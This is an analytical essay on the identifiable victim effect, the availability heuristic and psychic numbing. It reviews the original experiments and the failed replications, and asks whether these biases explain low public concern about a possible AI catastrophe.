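# Identifiable victims, availability and psychic numbing in responses to catastrophic risk

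## What are the three effects, and why do they bear on a harm that has not happened?

The identifiable victim effect, the availability heuristic and psychic numbing are patterns psychologists have reported in how people respond to danger and suffering. The identifiable victim effect is a claimed tendency to give more help or sympathy to one particular person in trouble than to people known only as a number. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely or frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. In current research, psychic numbing means that people's concern does not keep pace with the number of deaths.

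Researchers developed these ideas separately to explain charitable giving, misjudged risks and the world's indifference to genocide. People who worry about large future disasters tend to combine them, because together they would explain why societies pay for rescues but spend too little on prevention. An AI catastrophe, meaning a future event in which AI systems, misused or out of control, cause mass death or human extinction, looks like a harm that all three effects would lead people to neglect. Whether we can conclude that they do neglect it depends on what the experiments measured and what counts as neglect.

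### Identified and statistical lives

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the distinction behind the identifiable victim effect in a 1968 essay on what it is worth to save a life. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) quotes the passage, which is the starting point for much of the later research. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an operation costing thousands of dollars to live until Christmas, and he expected strangers to flood the post office with small coins. He then imagined a report that Massachusetts hospitals will decline without a sales tax, so that slightly more patients die of preventable causes. He thought few people would weep over that or write a cheque. The operation would only delay the girl's death, while the tax might prevent several deaths outright, so people would respond more strongly to the case with less at stake.

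The standard real case is Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours down a well in Texas in late 1987. Americans gave her family over $700,000, but according to Jenni and Loewenstein the money came in the months after her rescue, when it could no longer make her safer. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, say the same sum could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. That is $3,500 a life or less, which seems optimistic, but the comparison would still favour prevention at a much higher cost per life.

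An identified victim is a particular person who has already been singled out as harmed or in danger, whether or not anyone knows the person's name or face. Statistical victims are an unspecified number of people who are or will be harmed, and whom others know only as a count or a probability. Small and Loewenstein left out names and photographs in a charity appeal for a house. They told some people that the charity had already chosen a family and others that it would choose one, without revealing the family to either group. People who were told that the family had already been chosen gave more.

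In real cases, identified and statistical victims differ in several ways at once, and Jenni and Loewenstein separated four of these differences. First, identified victims are more vivid, because the media show their faces and interview their parents. Second, they will almost certainly die without help, whereas a statistical death is only probable. Third, they make up the whole group at risk. A crash that kills all 120 people on a plane kills everyone on board, but those deaths are a tiny share of the millions who fly. Fourth, people usually judge identified victims' cases after something has gone wrong, when blame is at issue and a cost-benefit calculation feels cold, but judge statistical victims in advance, when such a calculation feels normal.

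### What comes easily to mind

The availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973, concerns belief rather than sympathy. People who use it judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. To decide how dangerous flying is, for instance, they rarely look up the accident rate and instead rely on how easily they recall a crash. This usually works well enough, since common things tend to be easier to remember. It misleads when heavy news coverage or personal experience makes an event more memorable than it is frequent. It can also mislead about something that has never happened, because people who rely on memory find no examples and may take that as a sign of safety.

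Belief and sympathy can occur without each other. A person can think a famine very likely and care little about the people who would starve, or care a great deal about a disaster they are sure will never come.

### Two meanings of psychic numbing

The phrase "psychic numbing" comes from the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and originally had nothing to do with statistics. In April 1962 Lifton, who was in Japan to study Japanese youth, went to Hiroshima. It struck him that nobody had attempted a full psychological study of the survivors in the seventeen years since the atomic bombing. Zwigenberg (2023), in *Beyond the "Empire of Trauma"*, shows that many researchers had studied the survivors before Lifton, but with other aims. American survey teams wanted lessons for psychological warfare and for protecting Americans from a nuclear attack, a Japanese psychiatrist looked for brain lesions,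 and few researchers dealt with lasting mental suffering. Lifton interviewed seventy-five survivors over six months.

Lifton found that many survivors had closed down emotionally, and he called this psychic numbing. In a 2023 interview with Michigan Public, *What survivors of trauma have taught this eminent psychiatrist about hope*, he defined it as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". He thought it helped survivors up to a point. In a passage that Alvarez (1970) quotes, he describes a kind of denial: if I feel nothing, then death is not happening. Shutting off feeling spares the survivor a sense of complete helplessness, and the state is temporary and reversible. Zwigenberg reports a similar reaction in a visitor, Alexander Leighton, the psychiatrist who led the American survey team in 1945. Leighton was first angry and then numb, and wrote of trying to keep a nameless something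 tied down in a box inside another box.

In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), the psychologist Paul Slovic applied the phrase "psychic numbing" more widely. He tried to explain why decent people and their governments stand by during genocides such as the one in Rwanda in 1994, when killers murdered 800,000 people in 100 days. He attributed this to affect, the quick and sometimes unconscious sense that something is good or bad. He argued that images and attention produce feeling, and feeling moves people to help, but a large number brings up no image and so produces hardly any feeling. He drew curves on which the felt value of saving lives levels off, or even falls, as the number of lives grows. Researchers call an outright fall in sympathy or help, per victim or in total, compassion fade. Slovic's best example is the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said that he would risk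 his life for one suffering man yet could talk impersonally about a hundred million dead in a nuclear war that had not happened.

Lifton's survivors felt too much and shut it off to protect themselves, while Slovic's newspaper readers never felt much to begin with, and their indifference protects nobody. Slovic draws roughly this contrast himself, though he describes Lifton's term as covering rescue workers who needed to keep functioning. Lifton also applied it to the general public. In an interview on Columbia University's web page *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he argues that Americans took in the fact that hydrogen bombs could end the world and then pushed it out of awareness.

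Someone who seems indifferent to a forecast of human extinction may never have felt anything about it, or may have felt something and suppressed it, and the two look the same in a survey. A vivid picture could help in the first case but might make things worse in the second.

### What the studies vary and what they measure

| Effect | What researchers vary | What they usually record |
|---|---|---|
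| Identifiable victim effect | whether the victim is already a particular person | sympathy, donations |
| Availability heuristic | how easily examples come to mind | judged frequency or probability |
| Psychic numbing | how many people are dying or at risk | sympathy, donations, support for a life-saving measure |

A result for one of these outcomes need not hold for another. Even two measures of donations can give different results. In a laboratory game, Small and Loewenstein found that people gave larger sums to a partner who had already been drawn than to one yet to be drawn, but about the same share of people gave anything. In their charity appeal, both the sums and the share of givers were higher when the recipient had already been chosen. Jenni and Loewenstein instead measured how strongly people thought a risk deserved the government's attention. Someone might give five dollars to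 a hungry child without rating famine relief any higher as a government priority.

Politics adds further gaps between concern and restraint. Concern, as pollsters usually measure it, is whether people say they worry about a problem when asked. Salience is how high they rank it among important problems, and people can worry about many problems but vote on only a few. Action is what people then do, and it depends partly on efficacy, the belief that one's action will make a difference. Restraint is a decision by states, legislatures or companies to limit, delay or forbid a dangerous activity. It is even further removed from public concern because officials and executives make the decision, and their reasons may differ from the public's.

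Slovic's examples show how far public opinion can be from political action. The three main American networks gave the killing in Darfur 26 minutes of their nightly newscasts in all of 2004. Most viewers would presumably have condemned the killing if a pollster had asked them, but Slovic quotes the journalist Samantha Power's conclusion that no American president has ever suffered politically for indifference to genocide. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, forty years after the United Nations adopted it. Senator William Proxmire had by then made 3,211 speeches in its favour, but by Slovic's account ratification came only after Ronald Reagan backed it to atone for an embarrassing visit to a German cemetery where SS officials were buried. Donation experiments would not have predicted this, and Slovic's step from small laboratory gifts to the foreign policy of states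 is a conjecture. He says his account needs further testing.

### The equal-value benchmark

Calling a response biased requires a standard for the right response. The usual standard in this literature is that every life has equal value, so saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. The natural extension to an uncertain harm is to multiply the death toll by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people counts as eight million expected deaths.

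The standard that concern should rise in proportion to the number of deaths is disputed. Slovic also describes a standard on which large losses matter more than in proportion to their size, because they threaten the survival of the community as well as of its members. If that is right, a person who cares exactly ten times as much about ten times as many deaths still cares too little. In *Should the Numbers Count*, the philosopher Taurek imagines having a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five others who need a fifth each, and he does not accept that he ought to save the five. Someone who agrees with him will not think it a mistake for concern to stay the same as the number of deaths rises.

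Some scholars defend favouring identified victims, and Schelling seems to have been one of them. According to a summary by the economist Robert Frank, reproduced on the economics website Econlib, Schelling did not think it irrational that communities will spend millions on a trapped miner but refuse $200,000 for a highway guardrail that would save one life a year on average. He saw abandoning a known person in distress as very different from running a small risk on the road oneself. Jenni and Loewenstein report that scholars disagree about whether the preference is justified, and they add, sensibly, that the answer depends on what causes it. If the cause is vividness, then who gets help depends on media coverage, which is hard to defend as policy. It is easier to defend being more upset by a disease that kills a whole family than by one that kills as many people scattered across a country.

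Even someone who accepts that all lives have equal value should apply the principle carefully. It is a claim about what lives are worth, and nobody could grieve 800,000 times as much for Rwanda as for one neighbour. Feeling that levels off as deaths increase becomes an error only when decisions follow it. Donations are also a tricky test of the principle. If five dollars buys the same amount of food in a small famine as in a large one, a donor who values every life equally has no reason to give more or less to the large famine. On that assumption, donations that fall as the number of victims rises would violate the principle, but donations that stay level would not.

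### Why an AI catastrophe is a hard case

An AI catastrophe has no victims yet, not even in the minimal sense that Small and Loewenstein tested, where a family had been chosen but not named. Jenni and Loewenstein list four differences between identified and statistical victims. Three of them, vividness, certainty and timing, tend to reduce public concern about such a catastrophe. The fourth, the share of the group at risk, should make extinction trouble people a great deal, because the victims would be the whole of their group, just as identified victims are.

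There is also no past AI catastrophe to recall. Nuclear war is the nearest comparison, but people can recall Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *The Wisdom of Survivors* (Lifton, 2009) describes how survivors of those bombings brought their testimony to antinuclear movements, and how it shaped the way the doctors' movement imagined nuclear war. Lifton, a psychiatrist, was active in that movement, whose international body won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. No one can give such testimony about an AI catastrophe. People can recall smaller harms from the AI systems they already use and films about murderous machines, but it isn't obvious whether those memories raise or lower their estimates of the risk.

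The probability is also in dispute, which makes bias hard to demonstrate. A researcher can check people's beliefs about plane crashes against the accident record to see whether they guess too high or too low. A harm that has not happened has no such record, and specialists' estimates of its probability run from negligible to alarming. Someone may think the danger is remote because a lack of examples has misled them, or because they agree with the sceptical specialists. Low concern alone is therefore not evidence that any of the three effects is at work.

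Many of the donation experiments compare one child with two or eight, or with a few lines of famine statistics, so extending their results to eight billion deaths is guesswork. A participant deciding whether to give to a hungry child in Mali is safe and thinking about a stranger, whereas someone thinking about extinction has their own life and their children's lives at stake. Fear for oneself could make up for some of the sympathy that a large number fails to arouse, and the experiments on giving to strangers were not designed to test this.

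## Does one identified victim move people more than a statistic?

The identifiable victim effect became well known through a few experiments from around 2000, in which students and passers-by gave away a few dollars or said how much they would give. Later researchers pooled the results of 22 experiments and repeated two of the best-known ones, and they mostly found little or no effect. Some of the claim may still be true, because researchers have used the same name for several different comparisons, and the later results are stronger evidence against some of these than others.

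### Four possible causes

Jenni and Loewenstein treated vividness, certainty, the share of the group at risk and judging after the event as rival explanations, each of which could produce the effect alone. Vividness is the obvious candidate because earlier research had shown that a concrete example sways people more than fuller but duller statistics. A girl on live television should therefore move people more than a table of child deaths. Certainty would matter because people dislike sure losses. Most people would rather take an even chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for sure. Someone who thinks about deaths the same way will find one certain death worse than a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths, although the expected toll is the same.

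The share of a group that will die matters because it determines the risk to each member. If 25 people out of 100 will die, each faces a one-in-four risk, but if 25 out of 50,000 will die, the risk is one in 2,000. Economists had found that people will pay more than ten times as much to escape a 10% chance of death as to escape a 1% chance. Judging after the event is the difference that remains once the other three are removed.

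To separate the four causes, Jenni and Loewenstein wrote short accounts of risks and accidents in which each cause was either present or absent. Some people rated how much each risk deserved the government's attention, from one to five, and others compared the accounts directly. The share of the group at risk came out as the most important cause, and support for the other three was weak.

If people respond to the share of a group that is at risk, identifying a victim has no special effect of its own. Jessica McClure moved Americans because she was one out of one, and a village likely to lose a large share of its people should move them in much the same way. But the test may have understated the effect of vividness, because a paragraph in a questionnaire is much less vivid than live television. The share also depends on how the group is defined, as Jenni and Loewenstein admit. A disease that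 kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population kills as many people as one that kills a tenth of everybody, and it's hard to see why a health ministry should treat them differently.

### A recipient already chosen

Small and Loewenstein doubted that the share of the group fully explained the identified-victim effect. Any detail about a victim, even a first name, might attract sympathy by itself, so they varied only whether the recipient had already been chosen.

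In their laboratory game, students at Carnegie Mellon University received $10 in tokens, then drew cards that decided which half of them kept the money. Each keeper could share the $10 with one of the losers, identified only by a number. Some keepers drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who drew it first gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the others. About 46% of them gave at least half their money, compared with 19% of the others.

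For the charity appeal, the researchers paid 234 people at Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centres and other public places $5 to fill in an unrelated survey. Each person then read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, describing four families on its waiting list. The average gift was $2.93 when the charity had already chosen which family to help and $2.33 when it had yet to choose. In the first group, 69.5% of people gave something, compared with 56.9% in the second.

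This is the cleanest test of the distinction Schelling drew, because the two versions don't differ in vividness or group size. But the evidence is thin. If the wording made no difference, a gap as large as the one in the charity appeal would still turn up about one time in twenty. In the laboratory, the researchers assigned whole sessions of students to one version or the other, so anything peculiar to a session could have affected the result. The paper also gives 76 as both the number of students and the number who could give, although half the players had nothing to give.

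Small and Loewenstein thought that people feel more for a recipient who already exists, but they could not show it. They gave the charity letter to 42 other students and asked how sympathetic and responsible they felt, and whether they had imagined the family's situation. Answers were similar for both versions of the letter. The researchers suggested that people who only imagine giving are less emotionally involved than people who are holding the money, which may be true.

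### One child or eight

Small and Loewenstein deliberately left out faces and names, but the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov included them. In *The "Identified Victim" Effect* (2005), they gave 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem a story about either one sick child or eight. A new drug could cure the illness, but the hospital needed 1.5 million shekels, about $300,000, to pay for it, whether for one child or eight. The drug would reach all eight or none, so the share of the group that could be saved was the same in both stories. The students said how much they would give, and the table shows the averages in shekels, at roughly five to the dollar.

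| What the story revealed | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| Only the illness | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Personal details made almost no difference to what students would give the eight children, but they seemed to matter a good deal for one child. Students would give nearly twice as much in total to a single child with a name and picture as to eight children with names and pictures. Researchers call this preference for one victim over several the singularity effect.

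Kogut and Ritov argue that a single victim moves people more because people form an impression of one person as a coherent whole and readily take that person's point of view, but do both much less with a group. They cite a study by Redelmeier and Tversky in which doctors were more likely to order an extra test when considering a single patient than a group of similar patients.

Kogut and Ritov call the child in the version with the least detail unidentified, but this report would call that child identified, because the child is already a particular patient in a particular hospital. That is the sense of "identified" that Small and Loewenstein tested. Kogut and Ritov therefore measured what a name and a face add once a victim has been singled out.

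The results are also uncertain. Each version went to about 31 students, and in most versions the spread of their answers was larger than the average. Only the picture reliably increased what students offered the single child. Students also offered less to a child whose age they knew than to one they knew nothing about, which nobody had predicted and was probably due to chance. A second experiment with 112 students gave a similar pattern, with 53 shekels for a single child with a name and picture and 36 for a child without them. The plausible range for that effect ran from almost nothing to very large, as expected with fewer than thirty people in each group. Kogut and Ritov then found the pattern a third time, with real money.

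### Rokia and the famine figures

The best-known experiment compares a child's story with statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, paid people at a university in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey and then handed them a letter from the charity Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. The other listed facts about food shortages in Africa, such as that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed immediate food aid. People sealed whatever they wanted to give in an envelope.

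In the first study, half of the 121 participants began by reading a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. Without the lesson, people who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. With the lesson, gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36 while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26, so the lesson made people more consistent by reducing what they gave to Rokia.

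The lesson said that people give "more" to specific victims, which may have hinted that they give too much. The researchers checked this with 99 other people, half of whom read instead that people react "less" to statistics. The wording made no clear difference, and average gifts in all four groups were between $1.00 and $1.43.

In the third study, 159 people each received one of three letters. The letter with only Rokia's story raised an average of $2.38 per person, and the letter with only statistics showing how widespread the hunger was raised $1.14. The letter with both raised $1.43, which was reliably less than the story alone and about the same as the statistics alone.

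Small and colleagues concluded that deliberate thought reduces sympathy for an identified victim without creating sympathy for statistical victims. But the two letters differ in many ways. Rokia's letter promised that the money would go to her and improve her life, while the list of shortages mentioned no result. A reader could sensibly think that three dollars would help one girl but make no noticeable difference to 11 million people, and that belief could explain the gap in donations without any difference in sympathy. The same reasoning could explain why adding the figures to Rokia's story reduced donations.

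The researchers ran a fourth study to get around this problem. They had 165 people either do sums or write down their feelings about words such as "baby" before reading one of the letters. People who had done sums gave less to Rokia than people who had written about feelings, but the exercise made no clear difference to gifts from people who read the statistics. This supports the researchers' account, since doing a few sums should not change anyone's view of how far three dollars goes. However, the paper prints the same test statistic for the exercise's borderline overall effect and for its effect on gifts to Rokia, which it describes as strong, so at least one of the figures must be a misprint.

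They call the pattern inconsistent but don't claim that people give Rokia too much, because there is no correct amount to give a starving child. They also suspect that thinking can make people more generous towards those who attract little automatic sympathy. In a study they cite, participants decided whether AIDS patients deserved subsidised drugs. Liberals who had time to think helped patients who seemed to blame for their infection as much as other patients, but liberals whom the experimenters had distracted helped them less.

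### Is feeling the cause?

Most of these researchers think that identified victims arouse more feeling and that this feeling leads people to give more. In *Neural Underpinnings of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Genevsky, Vastfjall and colleagues asked people for donations, some of them inside a brain scanner. Participants gave more to orphans shown in photographs than to orphans shown as silhouettes. Kogut and Ritov found that students reported clearly more distress over a single child with a name and picture than over one without.

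Other measurements fit an emotional explanation less well. Rokia's readers gave more than twice as much as readers of the statistics but did not report reliably more sympathy or upset. Small and colleagues could only point to a closer correlation between feelings and donations among people who had read about Rokia without the lesson. In *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity*, Cryder and Loewenstein offer a broader explanation, that people give more to whatever seems tangible, including an identified victim. If they are right, a well-described project to help many people might raise nearly as much as one victim's story.

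### Pooling the experiments

Single experiments with thirty or forty people in each group often mislead, and the usual remedy is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 results and found a correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping, which is statistically significant but tiny. In an experiment where people can give up to $5 and their gifts typically vary by about $2, that correlation means an identified victim receives roughly 20 cents more. The gap between Rokia and the statistics in the third study was $1.24.

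Even 20 cents may be an overestimate. Journals prefer striking results, and researchers tend not to submit studies that found no effect, so the published average comes out too high. One sign of this bias is that smaller studies report larger effects. In this literature, the three studies best able to detect an effect found almost none, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of .004.

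Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, using methods that allow for missing studies. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* that the reanalysis reduced the correlation to .002, with a plausible range from 0 to .004. The data were about 15 times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one. Maier and colleagues rated the evidence that studies were missing as moderate and the evidence against the effect as strong.

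Even if the average effect is zero, there could be a real effect in some circumstances. Lee and Feeley found the effect reliable mainly for single victims, and for appeals that asked for money and showed a photograph of a poor child who was hardly to blame. The letter about Rokia fits that description almost exactly. Such letters may work where other appeals don't. Or the small, early experiments that found an effect by chance may have used such letters, which would make the letters look effective in Lee and Feeley's analysis. Repeating the Rokia experiment is the way to find out.

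### Running them again

Maier and colleagues tried to replicate the first Rokia study and found no support for the identifiable victim effect, though Majumder and colleagues describe the attempt as a conceptual replication, meaning that it tested the same idea without copying every detail. Partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that the type of victim explains, was .000, with a 95% confidence interval from .000 to .003. It was .06 in the first Rokia study, so even the top of the new range is a twentieth of the original figure.

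Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment. They recruited 2,003 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 1,835 after exclusions specified in advance. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much they would give to one sick child or to eight. They offered a single child an average of $2.75 with a name and picture and $2.85 without. For eight children, the averages were $2.72 with names and pictures and $2.70 without. Distress over the single child was nearly identical in the two versions, at 5.03 and 5.04 on a seven-point scale.

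With about 230 people in each group, Majumder and colleagues could rule out anything but a small effect. The upper end of their range is about 25 cents out of five dollars. Their range barely overlaps the original one, and only because the original was so imprecise.

Other recent findings are mostly similar. Majumder and colleagues report that Moche and Västfjäll found no overall effect of identifying a victim in three studies with 1,508 people from several countries (*Helping the child or the adult*, 2021). In another experiment, people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and in another, three adults attracted more help than one. Exceptions include a 2023 paper by Morvinski and Gordon-Hecker in which adding a photograph raised donations. Majumder and colleagues say their list of mixed findings is incomplete, and they may have been quicker to notice other failures after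 failing to replicate the effect themselves. Still, FORRT's atlas, part of an online record of replications, lists one attempt each for *The "identified victim" effect* and *Sympathy and callousness*, and both failed.

### How good are the excuses?

The new experiment on sick children used imaginary money, but that can't explain why Majumder and colleagues did not find the effect, because Kogut and Ritov's first two experiments also used imaginary money and found it. Defenders of the effect might still expect it to be stronger with real money, since Small and Loewenstein had suggested that people feel less when they only imagine giving. But in one study on Majumder and colleagues' list, Swedish participants were willing to give more to a single victim and did not actually do so.

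The name and picture made no difference to what the online participants offered, but other details of the story did. In some versions, Majumder and colleagues described the children as American or Russian. People offered $2.94 for a single American child and $2.58 for a single Russian one, and the gap was larger for groups of eight. Those who felt more distress also offered more money. People who take paid surveys at home may pay less attention than students facing a researcher with an envelope, but these responses show that the participants were reading.

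Audiences may also have changed. People have seen so many photographs of hungry children that another might not move them. Majumder and colleagues, who collected their data in 2019, answer that other psychological findings from the 1980s and 1990s still replicate. This is a weak reply because their examples are people's tendency to rate themselves above average and to confuse the face value of money with what it buys, which charity appeals would not have weakened. A better reply is that charities were already using poster children in the 1990s, so these appeals can hardly have been new to Kogut and Ritov's students. The large studies with results near zero also date from before 2016. And if audiences have grown numb to such appeals, nobody can use the effect now, even if it existed in 2005.

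I find none of these as serious as a problem with the materials.

Majumder and colleagues used distorted pictures. The original authors, who supplied them, warned of the distortion and advised taking new ones, but Majumder and colleagues kept them so that nobody could blame a failed replication on new pictures. The distortion matters because only a picture had produced a reliable increase in Kogut and Ritov's first experiment. The answer scale also stopped at $5, whereas the Israeli students could name any sum. About a third of participants in one version chose the maximum, and some of them might have offered more for a child they could see clearly. The scale was sensitive enough to show a modest gap between American and Russian children, so it probably did not hide a large effect, but it could have hidden a small one. Neither problem affects the reanalysis of the older studies.

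### How much to believe

A name, photograph or personal story probably adds a few cents to small donations on average, and quite possibly nothing. Chance and selective publication probably exaggerated the large gaps in the early experiments. The finding about deliberation is just as doubtful, because it depends on a gap in donations between Rokia and the statistics that Maier and colleagues could not find. The singularity effect is similarly doubtful when one victim is compared with a handful, but how giving changes with much larger numbers of victims is a separate question.

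Neither replication tested Small and Loewenstein's narrower claim that people give more once somebody has chosen the recipient. Two modest results support it, and it deserves a little credence until someone repeats the experiments with a few thousand people.

Public rescues are harder to judge because the cases we know are the ones that became famous, and nobody has counted the identified victims whom the public ignored. Besides the money for Jessica McClure, Small and colleagues mention £275,000 for Ali Abbas, a wounded Iraqi boy, and more than $48,000 to save a dog adrift on a ship in the Pacific. People make the same point about the photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian toddler who drowned in 2015. Experiments that hand people a letter and ask them to read it can't test one of the main effects a face might have, which is getting people to look in the first place. A photograph could have little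 effect on how much a person gives once they are reading, and still affect which disasters millions of people hear about.

Researchers have done the least testing on whether identified victims increase support for laws and precautions. Jenni and Loewenstein asked about government priorities and found that the share of the group at risk mattered more than whether the victim was vivid or certain to die. Majumder and colleagues list a 2021 study in which Byrd and Białek tested whether identified victims make people more willing to follow public health advice and found no strong support for the idea. Following health advice is closer to restraint than donating to Save the Children is, but it still differs from voting to ban something dangerous before anyone has died.

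## Why does a risk seem larger when examples come easily to mind?

People's support for a precaution depends partly on how likely they think the harm is. The charity experiments did not measure this judgment, because the children in them were already ill or hungry. Much of the argument about a catastrophe that has not happened is over whether it will.

The availability heuristic is the best-known account of how people judge likelihood without statistics. The evidence supports its core idea, that events seem more likely when examples come easily to mind, fairly well. There is less support for a popular extension, that people overestimate dramatic dangers because the news is full of them.

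### From recall to estimate

People who use the availability heuristic don't have to finish searching for examples, because they can sense early on how easily more would come. To test this in *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) gave 42 students seven seconds to guess how many words they could make in two minutes from a set of nine letters. Across sixteen sets, the average guesses had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of words students produced.

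In the best-known demonstration of how the heuristic misleads, 152 people said whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K are much easier to list than words with K in the middle. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because Tversky and Kahneman picked the five letters from the only eight consonants that are more common in third place. "First" is the right answer for most consonants, and someone who had noticed only that would make the same mistakes.

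Their study of famous names is more convincing. People listened to 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, asked to write down as many names as they could, recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones.

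### Forty-one causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) extended the idea from letters and names to 41 causes of death, from botulism to heart disease. They showed 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group they chose as well-informed citizens, and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans and by what ratio.

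People judged causes of death more accurately than the study's reputation suggests. Asked which of two causes killed more people, the students were right 71% of the time and the League members 77%, and both groups were usually right when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other. But strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, and only 20% of the students thought strokes killed more. Their average estimate was that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes.

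In another experiment, the researchers told students that about 50,000 people died in car accidents each year and asked them to estimate the yearly deaths from every other cause. The table gives some of the answers from 39 students, averaged in a way that reduces the effect of extreme guesses.

| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 0 | 88 |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
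| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The largest pattern in the students' guesses depended on how common a cause of death was, not how dramatic it was. They guessed too high for nearly all the rare causes and too low for nearly all the common ones, with the switch at about 800 deaths a year. Lichtenstein and colleagues called this the primary bias and drew a curve through it. Floods, tornadoes, homicide and accidents lay above the curve, while diabetes, stroke, asthma and heart disease lay below it, which they called the secondary bias. The students guessed fewer than half the true number of homicides, so when people cite the study to show that the public overestimates homicide, this is true only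 relative to the curve.

The estimates also depended on how the question was asked. Thirty-one other students, who were given 1,000 deaths by electrocution as a reference point instead of 50,000 by car, gave lower estimates for most causes but ranked the causes in nearly the same order. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked how deadly various conditions are in four equivalent ways and got similar rankings each time but very different absolute figures. A poll's average estimate of the probability of human extinction is unreliable for the same reason. How people rank extinction from AI relative to extinction from nuclear war is probably more reliable.

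A harm with no recent cases can still seem dangerous if people have a clear idea of it. Nobody in the United States had died of smallpox since 1949, yet students estimated that it killed 88 people there a year. Of the students who compared pairs of causes of death, only 26% knew that smallpox vaccination killed more Americans than the disease. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people confuse how often a disease kills with how likely it is to kill someone who has it.

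Knowing about the bias did not help people correct for it. The researchers told 30 students that vivid memories and publicity distort estimates of risk and asked them to adjust for this, but they did no better than students who were not warned. Another group saw earlier participants' mistaken answers, with an explanation of the likely causes, and tried to improve on them. Their answers were closer to the truth than the originals 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for people who saw the same answers without the explanation.

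### The news is biased, but are readers?

Lichtenstein and colleagues blamed the secondary bias partly on newspapers. They read the daily paper in Eugene, Oregon, on 184 days of 1975 and counted the deaths it reported. Nineteen of the 41 causes of death in their study never appeared, including diabetes and breast cancer. Homicide killed fewer people than suicide, but the paper reported it 9.6 times as often.

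Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published a companion analysis of newspapers in 1979. The web article *Charting Death* quotes their finding that newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on all diseases, and that the homicide articles were more than twice as long as those on deaths from disease and accidents. The quotation also gives the number of deaths from disease as almost 1,000 times the number from homicide. The ratio is about 92 by the figures of Lichtenstein and colleagues, so the quoted number probably has an extra zero, but the imbalance between coverage and deaths is striking at either ratio.

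The mismatch between news coverage and causes of death has lasted. FlowingData's *Mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) describes a comparison by the research group Our World in Data of American deaths with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Homicide and drug overdoses got far more attention than their death tolls would suggest, and heart disease and cancer got less. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death* describes a study with a similar result for chronic illness, which accounts for 70% of American deaths but gets less coverage than homicide and terrorism.

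People do not seem to consistently overestimate dramatic causes of death, although textbooks have said for decades that newspaper coverage leads them to. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, sorted the 41 causes of death from the original American study into 22 dramatic and 17 undramatic ones, leaving two out, and looked for later studies that had measured both media coverage and people's estimates. He found two, one German and one Swiss, both of which he had co-written. The media over-reported dramatic causes in all three countries, but only the American students overestimated them. The combined data were about seven times as likely if people's errors were unrelated to drama than if they were related. Most of the further studies that had collected only people's estimates also showed no such pattern.

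In all three countries, the number of deaths from each cause that people knew of among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Pachur thinks people remember the murders on the news but give them little weight, because they know that news is a poor guide to what usually happens. If so, they still use the availability heuristic but are more selective about their examples than Tversky and Kahneman assumed.

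This is a better test than the original, which did not formally compare dramatic and undramatic causes. But the German and Swiss studies had only 45 and 85 participants, and Pachur compared the order in which people ranked the causes, which he admits could miss subtler distortions. He took his labels of dramatic and undramatic causes from the 1978 paper, but he reached the same conclusion using 250 other people's ratings of how dramatic each cause is.

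Particular risks may still be exceptions. In an American study discussed below, the typical guess for yearly homicides was 145,000, but the true figure was 19,362. However, the same people guessed 40,000 deaths from skin cancer, nearly five times the true figure, even though skin cancer is not a prominent news topic.

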